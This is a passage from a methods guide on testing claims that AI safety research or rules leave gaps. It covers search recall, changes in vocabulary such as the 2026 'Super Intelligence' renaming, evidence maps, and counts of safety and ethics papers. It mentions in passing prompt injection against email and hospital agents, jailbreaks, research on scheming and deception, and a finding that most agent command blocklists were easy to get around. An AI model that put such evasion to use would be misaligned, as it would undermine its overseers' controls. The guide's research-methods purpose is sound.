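The rows are not a ranking, because the tests used different subjects and standards of relevance. Some low scores result partly from flaws in the benchmark. An agent loses a point for skipping a paper cited only for its software, which it arguably shouldn't, and gets no credit for finding a good article missing from the 2006 table. Models also change quickly, and some newer than those in the table are already in use. Anyone who relies on such a tool for a gap claim should test it on their own benchmark set.

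Running the search several times is also worthwhile. Romanov and Niederer (2025) found in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* that combining the results of several runs roughly doubled the coverage of the literature. Applying capture-recapture to two runs of one model would underestimate the number of missing papers, because both runs share the model's tendencies and the databases it can reach.

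Most of this evidence comes from outside AI safety, much of it from biomedicine. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) introduces the first large test collection of computer science reviews with the original search strings, which should make it possible to check whether the medical results hold in computer science. Searches for forum posts and company reports would still need separate tests.

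### Topics with no known literature

Every method so far requires some known relevant documents. Relative recall divides by the size of the benchmark set, and capture-recapture divides by the overlap between two searches. Gap claims are about topics where nobody knows of any literature, so both divisors are zero and neither method can give an estimate.

When a topic has no known papers, a searcher can estimate a search's recall by testing it on the closest topics that do. Suppose someone claims that nobody has studied prompt injection against AI agents that order drugs for hospitals. Researchers have published work on prompt injection against assistants that read email, and on the security of hospital software. The searcher builds a benchmark set of papers for each of these two topics, then runs the planned search in the same sources, changing only the words that name the topic. If relative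 recall is 0.85 on email assistants and 0.4 on hospital software, the search finds most of what AI researchers write but misses much of what hospital engineers write. The searcher uses the lower figure, because a missing paper could come from either group.

Even that figure is probably optimistic, because a neighbouring topic with thirty known papers has settled terms and its papers get cited, while the only paper on a neglected risk may have an odd title and no readers.

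The review of low birth weight by Koivu and colleagues used one search template for 43 interventions. It had fixed blocks of terms for pregnant women, birth outcomes and study type, and only the block for the intervention changed. Some interventions appeared to have too little published research to judge. With this design, a benchmark set for the well-studied interventions also tests the fixed blocks used for the neglected ones. It cannot test the block that names the neglected intervention, and the wrong terms there would produce a false gap.

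Koivu's team reduced that danger by often searching for the risk factor instead of the treatment. A search for "depression" in pregnancy finds treatments from yoga to antidepressants, including ones the searcher hadn't thought of. The equivalent for the hospital example is to leave out "prompt injection" and read everything on the security of automated drug ordering. That takes longer, but the searcher no longer needs to know which term for the attack an undiscovered paper uses.

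## How changes in vocabulary produce false gaps

Even a careful searcher may not know the right word for a subject because of terminology drift, which includes changes in wording over time and differences between communities.

### How seldom two people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. Their simulations showed that if a system recognises only its designer's favourite word for each thing, users fail to find what they want 80 to 90 per cent of the time in many common situations. Durusau, who blogs about indexing, quotes the paper's remedy, a list of alternative names for each thing, which raised success rates three- to fivefold.

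A made-up example shows how much a list of names helps. Suppose 30 per cent of the authors who write about a risk use one name for it, 20 per cent use another, and two more names have 10 per cent each. The other 30 per cent are split evenly among thirty more names. Two authors picked at random use the same name with probability 0.3² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.01², or 0.153. That is also the average recall of a searcher who types the first name that comes to mind. Someone who searches for the most popular name finds 30 per cent of the papers. Joining the top four names with OR finds 70 per cent, 4.6 times the average searcher's result.

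Searches of an established literature do better than this, because its authors share terms and an abstract has room for several of them. The 0.20 figure applies better to subjects that have no agreed name yet, and many gap claims are about such subjects.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote in 1904 about what became known as the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because their names do. People who commit the jangle fallacy report false gaps because they don't count work done under another name. The jingle fallacy more often makes a topic look covered when it isn't.

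### Official renamings

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. In 2023 the institute had been called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security".

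Searching by initials only partly solves the problem. The British institute is still AISI, so a search for AISI finds its documents from before and after the name change, but also finds those of Japan's AI Safety Institute and the American Iron and Steel Institute. The American body's initials changed from AISI to CAISI, which a whole-word search for AISI does not match. Canada's AI Safety Institute also uses the initials CAISI.

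An organization's work can change along with its name. When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If a search under both names finds nothing from the institute on bias after that date, the gap may be real. A searcher who treated the names as exact synonyms might wrongly assume that the earlier work had continued.

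The largest renaming came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the order covers new correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless amended. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, advises companies to expect two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not all.

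| Date | Change of name | A search for the old name alone misses | A search for the new name alone misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute | The institute's later reports | Its work from late 2023 to early 2025 |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The center's later guidance and agreements | The institute's earlier guidance and agreements |
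| September 2026 | "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in US federal documents | New federal documents that use only the new term | Nearly all earlier federal documents, plus statutes and California's rules |

The change was gradual. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the order, recorded that on 2 October the government's site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled SI.gov and no longer used "AI". Other pages mix the two terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, introduced it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times.

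Retitling also makes dates unreliable. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a web page created in June 2017 and modified on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. Anyone who counts uses of the phrase by publication date would place NIST's use of it nine years too early. The White House also renamed an earlier document when, as Inside the Suits noticed, its fact sheet on the order referred to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" of March 2026, six months before the new term became official. A reader who searches for that title may find nothing and wrongly conclude that no such framework exists.

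### Two communities with different words

Differences between research communities are harder to spot because no one announces them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, all retrieved by July 2025. The ethics papers were the complete output of two conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so the safety set combined an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual authors.

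They calculated how much more likely each word was to appear in one collection than in the other. Words about injustice, racial disparity, recourse (a person's means of challenging a decision) and facial recognition belonged almost entirely to ethics. Words about catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and out-of-distribution errors (failures on data unlike the training data) belonged to safety.

Such a list can't show whether the two fields study different things or describe the same things differently, though facial recognition is plainly a difference of subject. To separate the two, one of the researchers sorted the papers by hand, using their titles and abstracts, into risk categories drawn from both fields. The fields shared several categories, including misleading benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their outputs. Ethics papers mostly approach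 that difficulty through explanations of automated decisions, while safety papers favour mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal computations.

Suppose someone claims that nobody has studied whether explanations of AI decisions make users trust those decisions too much. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" and "trust" could find almost nothing, because the work is mostly in the ethics literature under "explainable AI". The gap would be false for research as a whole, though it might be real within AI safety research. But "explainable AI" and "mechanistic interpretability" are not always interchangeable. A paper on explaining a refused loan does not cover the risk that a model hides its goals, and treating the terms as synonyms would wrongly count it as covering that risk.

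### One word with several meanings

"Superintelligence" now has two meanings. In the industry, as Giella reports, it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The September order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which includes spam filters. Someone who searches federal documents for safeguards against superintelligence could therefore find many safeguards unrelated to superhuman machines and conclude that the government has the problem under control.

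Congress may add to the confusion. Representative Ted Lieu of California said Congress would use "SI" only for models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it. "SI" also stands for the International System of Units, on which NIST has published for decades.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "value alignment" overloaded. Safety researchers often use it to mean methods for training a model on human preferences, while ethicists often mean the question of whose values a system should follow. A large literature on training methods does not settle the ethicists' question, so a count of "alignment" papers is poor evidence that anyone has addressed that question.

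Policy-makers and researchers also use the terms of trustworthy AI differently. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Toney and colleagues that measured these differences. So even if a word appears in both a law and many papers, the papers may not address what the law requires.

An ambiguous word can also cause a false gap, because it returns so many irrelevant records that the searcher narrows the query. A search for "agent" and "fraud" returns papers about estate agents and insurance agents. Adding "language model" removes them, but it also removes papers that discuss fraud by "AI assistants" without using the term "language model".

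### New terms for older problems

Programmers began to use the term "prompt injection" in 2022, so a search for it returns a literature that seems to start that year. But in 1988 the computer scientist Norman Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program with more authority than its user, who tricks it into misusing that authority. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to certain system files. A user named the billing file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

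When an AI assistant obeys a malicious email, it uses its owner's authority for a stranger. This kind of prompt injection is much like the confused deputy problem, which security researchers have worked on for decades. It would therefore be false to claim that nobody has studied how to stop a program from misusing borrowed authority. Hardy's remedy, which ties permission to each particular request, applies to an assistant that can send payments, but his paper doesn't address how a language model might tell instructions from data.

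Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when fields don't engage with each other's work, one can rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. The later papers then cite one another, and readers who follow those citations can miss the older work. When a literature seems to begin abruptly, that is a reason to check whether earlier work used another name for the problem.

### Broad terms that split

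As a field grows, specific terms replace the general one. Work on interpretability now includes sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into simpler features, and circuit analysis, which traces the parts of a model that carry out a task. An author writing for specialists may put only "sparse autoencoder" in the title. Someone who searches only for "interpretability" may then think interest is leveling off when research is increasing.

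Older papers on "adversarial attacks" may contain results about what people now call jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. A search for "jailbreak" will miss most of these papers. Searching for the broader term finds them, but also returns many papers on fooling image classifiers, so the searcher has to read the results to sort them.

### Widening a search

The simplest way to check a suspected synonym is to search for each term alone and then for either term in one search. Beall and Kafadar (2008) did this for 90 pairs of single-word synonyms in Yahoo's web index, to measure how many pages a searcher misses by using only one word of a pair. If the old name of a risk returns 40 relevant papers, the new name returns 60, and the combined search returns 90, then a search for the new name alone misses a third of the known papers. The check works only for names the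 searcher already knows.

A searcher can find more names for a subject by noting every phrase used for it in the documents already found, adding the promising ones to the query, and repeating until a round brings in nothing new that is relevant. Documents written while a name is changing are especially useful because they often give both names. For example, Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" in a post on 2 October 2026. Searching for "formerly known as" or "also called" next to a known term can turn up similar pairs. But this method tends to find only the names used in one community. A hundred AI safety papers may never contain the phrase that insurers use, so the searcher needs at least one document from outside that community, or someone who works outside it.

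When the date of a change in vocabulary is known, searching for both old and new terms across the whole period is safer than using different terms before and after the change, because web pages may have been retitled. The date can then help interpret the results. For American federal documents, a search split by date would use "artificial intelligence" and "AI" up to 29 September 2026, and both vocabularies after that. Archived copies preserve the old wording of pages that agencies have overwritten. Splitting a search by date is less useful for research, where drift in vocabulary rarely has a date.

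Following citations does not depend on vocabulary. A paper's references lead to older work, and the papers that cite it lead to newer work, perhaps under a newer name. But neither route reaches older work that nobody cited, and searches for a new term often miss such work.

Citations between communities are also sparse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to read the papers, and it judged that 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. If the ethics papers were independent, the chance that none refers to AI safety would be 0.42 for three papers and 0.06 for ten, so a search that starts from ten is much more likely to find a reference. But a passing reference seldom leads to the particular paper a searcher needs, and ten papers by one group of colleagues are not independent.

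The remaining method is to search by meaning. A language model computes a list of numbers, called a text embedding, for each passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The searcher writes a paragraph describing the risk, and software ranks documents by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings and the paragraph's. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A paper on "adversarial instructions in tool outputs" can rank highly even if the paragraph says only "prompt injection".

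A search that ranks documents by similarity to the query always returns results, even when none are relevant, so the searcher has to decide how far down to read. Finding nothing relevant in the first 200 results is evidence of a gap only to the extent that the ranking puts relevant documents near the top. The searcher can test this by checking where a benchmark set of relevant documents appears in the ranking.

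Search by meaning can also fail when a word's meaning has changed recently. A model trained before September 2026 learned what "super intelligence" means from writing about superhuman minds, and may misplace a federal notice that uses it for ordinary software. Results also vary between models. Semitsu and colleagues had five language models rate, from 0 to 5, how similar pairs of AI safety policy documents were on 15 subjects. The choice of model changed the results substantially, and the models' scores differed from those of three human experts by one to two points on average. This evidence is indirect because the models compared summaries and did not use embeddings, but it is a reason to run a search by meaning with more than one model.

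### Revising one query

Suppose that in December 2026 a researcher uses a catalogue that searches only titles to find out whether any US president has issued an executive order on AI safety since October 2023. Six orders from that period can serve as a test, though they are not a full list.

The Federal Register, where the US government publishes presidential orders, includes President Biden's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Trump's 2025 orders include *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which set up a programme to use AI in science. His 2026 orders include *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* and the September order on terminology.

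The researcher begins with the government's current term and changes one thing at a time. An asterisk stands for any ending, so safe\* matches "safe" and "safety".

| Version of the title search | Orders it adds |
|---|---|
| "super intelligence" AND safety | None |
| ("super intelligence" OR "artificial intelligence") AND safety | None |
| Replace safety with safe\* | *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* |
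| Replace safe\* with (safe\* OR secur\*) | *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* |
| Remove the safety terms | *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*; *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* |
| Add OR AI, as a whole word | *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* |
| Search the full text as well as titles | *Launching the Genesis Mission* |

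Someone who stopped at the second version of the query would report a false gap, even after allowing for the change of name, because the 2023 title has "Safe" where the query had "safety". Each later version requires more reading. The order on "woke AI" concerns political bias in models that the government buys, which most people would not count as safety. The policy framework order matters to anyone who claims that state laws cover a risk, because it directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws, although its title makes it look irrelevant.

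An order found in a search may not refute a claimed gap. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so it can't refute a claim about rules in force in December 2026. The June 2026 order might. According to the machine-written summary in its AGORA entry, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order under two titles, one with "Artificial Intelligence" and one with "AI", so a whole-word search for "AI" finds it there but misses its title in the Federal Register.

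Searching titles for any synonym of AI would have missed the Genesis Mission order, whose title names only the programme. A researcher might still have found it through the Energy Department's later announcement of Genesis Mission awards, which mentions "Super Intelligence", by tracing the programme back to the order that created it.

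## What counts of research papers can show

An empty search can support the claim that nobody has studied a risk. Many writers make a softer claim, that researchers have studied it little, or much less than some other risk. Supporting that claim requires collecting a whole literature, sorting it into categories and counting the papers in each. A standard tool for this in health and social policy research is the evidence map, a grid showing how many studies exist for each combination of topic and outcome.

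### Building an evidence map

*Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) describes how teams make these maps for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of research on social programmes. A team first states which people, programmes, outcomes and kinds of study its question covers. For example, a map of research on homelessness might leave out people who lost their homes in natural disasters.

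The team then designs the grid, which White and colleagues call the most important stage. The rows are usually programmes and the columns outcomes, so one cell might hold every study of how addiction support affects housing stability. The categories should cover the whole subject without overlapping, so that each study has an obvious place. Organisations the team consults tend to want a row for their own programme, but White and colleagues advise keeping to a few broad categories.

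The team making an evidence map follows the rules for systematic reviews when it searches for and screens studies. It searches several databases, has two people screen the results, and checks registers for studies in progress, which may fill empty cells within the next year. It often screens 15,000 to 30,000 records for one map. Coders then assign each study to its cells, using a written dictionary that defines every category.

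Khalil, Welch and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* that teams write a protocol before starting a mapping review, but more than 70 per cent of the mapping reviews they had examined did not include one. Without a protocol, readers can't tell whether the team chose its categories before or after seeing where the studies fell.

### Reading an empty cell

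An evidence map shows which studies exist but not what they found. An empty cell means that the search found no eligible study for that combination of row and column. White and colleagues advise an agency whose programme falls in an empty cell to stop calling the programme evidence-based, and either to collect evidence or to switch to a programme that has some. A research funder can treat the cell as a candidate for new studies and weigh it against its own priorities. A cell with many studies but no review points to a gap in reviews.

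The number of empty cells depends heavily on the size of the grid. White's team suggests at most about 25 rows and 25 columns, or 625 cells. If a map has 300 studies and each goes in one cell, at least 325 cells will be empty, or about 387 if the studies fall at random. On a five-by-five grid, 300 studies placed at random would almost certainly leave no cell empty. An empty cell is therefore stronger evidence of a gap when the cells around it hold dozens of studies.

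A full cell can also mislead. For example, a review may look for studies of school meals worldwide and find none from poor countries. If coders go by what the review set out to cover, it will still appear in a map of research on poor countries, which is false coverage. According to White and colleagues, map users who open such a review are "surprised, disappointed or annoyed". Coding reviews by the studies they contain avoids this.

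Counting studies also ignores their quality, so many maps show quality separately. In the maps of 3ie (2024), an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, a larger bubble means more evidence in the cell. Bubbles for finished reviews are coloured green, amber or red to show how much confidence the reviews' methods deserve.

### Sorting 69,290 conference papers

Two recent studies of AI research used a similar procedure, but they took all the papers from a list of conferences instead of searching databases, and they used language models for much of the sorting. Silva and Oduro published the more recent one, *Whose Safety?*, in November 2026.

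Silva and Oduro start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity. They think the scope of AI safety works the same way. Researchers in the field treat biological weapons and loss of control over AI as catastrophes and racism as "bias", and so decide whose harm counts as harm to everyone. Silva and Oduro argue that nobody can make AI safe without addressing anti-Blackness. They predicted that as safety research grew, research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety research appeared, that safety researchers would rely on tests of models and rarely on evidence from people, and that authors would describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure had caused it. They also stated what would refute each prediction.

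To test these predictions, they collected the main-track papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025 and kept the 69,290 with a usable abstract. Of these, 97.5 per cent came from conferences on machine learning or language processing, and the rest came from three conferences on ethics and society.

A cheap language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. It was instructed to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases, because a later stage could remove papers but not restore them. It kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers. A second model with longer instructions then removed papers that mentioned ethics or safety only in passing, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The second model also recorded each paper's methods, whether the abstract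 mentioned harm to people, and how it treated race.

Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers by 1,282 to 1,213. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11 per cent mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Only 8 safety papers mention race, 6 of them just as a dataset attribute, and none names Black communities.

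Across both classes, 254 papers treat race as a substantial or central topic. More than half, 139, appeared at the three ethics conferences, and only 3 describe the harm in safety terms. Several of the others report that filters for toxic language, or the training that makes models behave better, harm speakers of African American English, but they frame the problem as one of ethics.

### Checking the labels

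Silva and Oduro had another company's model repeat the sorting on samples. After the samples were weighted to match the whole collection, the two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98 per cent of papers. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label dominates. Two coders who each marked a random 99 per cent of papers "no mention of race" would agree about 98 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning complete agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for keeping or dropping a paper and 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities. It was only 0.46 for whether the concern was more than a side note, so the total of 2,182 is less certain than the counts about race.

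One of the two researchers then judged all 131 disagreements on the labels behind the main findings, and sided with the original label in 96. In 12 cases the models disagreed about whether a paper named Black communities, and the original label was wrong in 4, each time because it missed that the paper did. This check could not catch errors that both models made.

The second model's check also covered few of the papers behind the headline result. It reread all 254 papers focused on race but only 100 randomly chosen safety papers that were not focused on race. If the first model had overlooked race in one safety paper in a hundred, it would have missed about 22 papers, and a random sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time. The true number of safety papers that mention race may therefore be several times 8, though still small.

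### A different definition of safety

The larger uncertainty is in the definition of "safety", because communities use the word differently. Silva and Oduro count as safety research any work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from AI companies' safety policies and the field's research agendas, because the company policies determine which risks trigger action. They classify a paper on social bias in a language model as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They acknowledge that the finding that race research counts as ethics therefore follows partly from their definition.

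The earlier study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), used a broader definition and had a different aim. Roytburg and Miller argue that safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers see it as one of justice, and that each side needs the other. They think the two are kept apart more by social and institutional barriers than by intellectual ones, and they propose shared benchmarks, joint conference tracks and combined methods.

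The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. On a test set, the keywords matched 91 per cent of known safety papers and 80 per cent of known ethics papers. The test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so the keywords probably do worse on other papers. The language model could not recover papers the keywords had missed.

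Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined researchers on the same side. Among pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the labels at random. But about half of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists, so the separation is far from complete.

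Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. Of the 2,091 that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, Silva and Oduro put 81.1 per cent in their own ethics class. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27.3 per cent in safety, with 31.0 per cent in reliability and explainability, 32.1 per cent in general machine learning and 9.6 per cent in ethics. These are first-stage classes, so the share of confirmed safety papers can only be the same or lower. For example, Roytburg and Miller count work on making any model robust to unusual inputs as safety, while Silva and Oduro mostly class it as reliability.

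Two careful teams can therefore agree on what ethics research is but disagree on nearly three quarters of the papers that one of them calls safety. Any finding about how much safety research covers depends on which papers count as safety research. The table shows what would happen to the main findings under two broader definitions.

| Finding by Silva and Oduro | If safety also included reliability and explainability | If safety also included social bias in models |
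|---|---|---|
| 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race | Unknown, because they did not code race in that class | The number rises, because papers on racial bias move into safety |
| No safety paper names Black communities | Unknown, for the same reason | Probably false, because some of the 77 ethics papers that name them would move |
| Safety papers outnumber ethics papers in 2025 | Still true, by a wider margin | Still true, by a wider margin |
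| 254 safety or ethics papers focus on race | The number may rise | Unchanged |
| 3 of those 254 use safety vocabulary for the harm | May change slightly | Unchanged |

The last two findings and the concentration of race research at three small conferences are more reliable because they don't depend on where the border between safety and ethics lies. For a gap claim, it is safer to count a topic across every class where it might appear than within one disputed class.

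Silva and Oduro conclude that AI safety does not address anti-Blackness. Someone could reply that this is a division of labour, since the study found 254 papers on race and how they are labelled matters little. Their best answer is the work on toxicity filters, where safety measures themselves cause harm that safety researchers seldom discuss. They also argue that company policies define safety and so affect which research gets funding. The disagreement is about who should be responsible for the problem, which counting papers can't settle.

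### What titles and abstracts hide

Both studies classified papers from their titles and abstracts, and an abstract mostly covers a paper's main results. A team that tests a chatbot for twenty kinds of bad behaviour may report its results on racial stereotypes only in a table in the body of the paper. If one safety paper in twenty did something like that, 109 papers would contain evidence on race, but the count from titles and abstracts would still be 8. The finding that none of the 2,182 papers names Black communities is strong evidence about what safety researchers present as their subject, but much weaker evidence about what they have measured.

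Abstracts can also refer to a subject without naming it. Silva and Oduro found in their own review that the models had missed phrases such as "dark-skinned patients", so they call their count of 77 papers naming Black communities a minimum. They plan to recode a sample from the full texts. Anyone making a gap claim from abstracts could do the same on a small scale. If the full texts of 100 randomly chosen papers from the class contain nothing on the risk, then with 95 per cent confidence at most about 3 per cent of the class deals with it.

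Counting only papers from selected conferences also leaves out relevant work. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, workshops, journals and company reports. They found only 28 safety papers mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk, and concluded that the field hardly studies the catastrophes it warns about. That may be true of these conferences, but their counts leave out the company and institute reports that contain much of the testing for dangerous capabilities.

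### Categories with one paper

Small categories are even harder to interpret. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveys research on limiting the damage that AI agents can do when they run commands on a computer. Rashidi checked each paper against its abstract page and sorted 39 papers into 17 categories. Eight categories contained a single paper, among them control of an agent's network traffic, records of what an agent has done, and the security of add-on packages. He writes that these directions may be new, or that his search may have missed other papers on them.

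His search terms make the second explanation plausible. He started with words such as "sandbox", "access control" and "Model Context Protocol" (a standard for connecting agents to outside tools), and added others as he went. Isolation, access control and the protocol each have four to six papers. The starting terms he lists do not include "network traffic", "records" or "packages". He also did not test how many relevant papers his search missed.

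Jailbreaks, one of the eight categories, has only one paper because Rashidi excluded most work on manipulating a model's text and kept this one as background. Silva and Oduro found 422 conference papers mainly about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Someone who cited Rashidi's count without reading his inclusion rules would report a large gap that doesn't exist.

Good-Turing estimation, a rule from statistics, gives a rough idea of how much such a search has missed. It estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new kind as the share of items so far that are the only one of their kind. Here that share is 8 ÷ 39, or about one in five. The rule assumes that papers turn up at random, which is not how searches work, but a ratio that high suggests Rashidi had not yet found all the categories, let alone all the papers in them.

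Assigning each paper to one category also makes some counts too low. Rashidi notes that several papers combine mechanisms from more than one category. If a paper counted under access control also covers network traffic, the network traffic count leaves it out.

### Specialists' judgments of neglect

Another way to find neglected topics is to ask people who know the field. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, identifies "evidence gaps". A panel can reasonably use that phrase for a question that many studies have failed to answer, as well as for one that nobody has studied. There may be hundreds of papers on how models score in tests of hacking skill and still no good evidence on how much we can learn from those scores about real attacks. That subject would look well covered in a count of papers.

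Surveys of experts quantify such judgments. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated how much solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. They also rated how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Each area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings.

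The top-scoring area, at 21.25, was forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow. Its importance rating of 5 came from three people. If one of them had answered 4, the score would have been 19.8 and the area would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because they had too few ratings. They invited people who had written about each area, and since the replies were anonymous, they could not check whether people favoured their own subject. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list of 105.

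Survey respondents did not rate how neglected each area was or estimate how many people or how much money it already had. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless describe dangerous-capability evaluations as undercapitalized relative to their importance. That may be true, and some respondents complained about a lack of funding for talent, but the scores can't show it, because an area can be important and tractable and still have plenty of money.

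A high importance rating combined with few papers is a better argument for neglect than either alone. O'Brien's respondents ranked evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks second, and evaluations of deception and similar behaviour third. Silva and Oduro found 11 conference papers mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations and 14 about scheming and deception. Companies and institutes also publish work outside these conferences, which weakens the argument. Interpretability had 761 papers, the most of any safety topic, but respondents still put validating and applying its methods among the fifteen most promising areas.

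Importance also differs from value for money. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by Irregular, a company that works on AI security with laboratories and governments, ranks items separately on each. The most cost-effective items are basic ones such as shared resources and assessment protocols, while the most important tend to need governments or large institutions. Finding few papers on one of the most important items therefore doesn't show that it needs more papers.

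### Why few papers may be enough

Counting papers gives each one equal weight. The only paper in Rashidi's category on agents that do more than they were asked reports about 7,500 test runs, on four agent products and six underlying models. Another category has two papers, which Rashidi considers the most consequential in the literature. One of them tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found that 69 to 98.6 per cent were easy to get around, depending on the method. A dozen small demonstrations would probably have produced less knowledge than these papers, despite adding more to the count.

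Growth can also look different depending on whether it is measured as a count or a share. Ethics papers focused on race roughly quadrupled, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025. Over the same period the ten conferences roughly tripled in size, and race stayed at 5 to 7 per cent of ethics papers. Someone could report rapid growth from the count or stagnation from the share. Judging whether the topic is neglected also requires knowing how many papers the problem needs, which neither figure shows.

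One way to judge whether a topic has too few papers is to ask what decision depends on the evidence. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often an AI agent orders the wrong drug after receiving a malicious message. If no one has measured this for any comparable system, even one good study could change what the hospital does, so a count of zero is a serious shortage. If the question is only whether hidden instructions can mislead an AI assistant, a few careful demonstrations settle it, and a hundredth paper would add very little.

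## Scoring governance documents against lists of risks

Counts of papers can support claims only about gaps in research. To look for gaps in rules, analysts examine laws, standards and company policies. They choose a corpus of these documents, a taxonomy (a fixed list of categories, here of AI risks) and a scale for how fully a document deals with a risk. A person or a language model then reads every document and scores it on each risk. The scores form a grid with a row for each risk and a column for each document, and analysts report the rows with the lowest scores as possible gaps.

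Suppose a corpus holds a law against faked recordings of election candidates, a regulator's guidance on automated lending, and an AI company's policy on dangerous models. The risks on the list are election manipulation, unfair lending, biological weapons and job losses. Each document scores high on one of the first three risks, and none scores on job losses. This shows only that these three documents don't deal with job losses. The law on unemployment insurance may do so, but it isn't in the corpus.

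### The AGORA archive

In the largest exercise of this kind, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that keeps a taxonomy of AI risks, scored about 1,000 documents from AGORA, the database of AI laws and policies. It had help from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank whose Emerging Technology Observatory runs AGORA.

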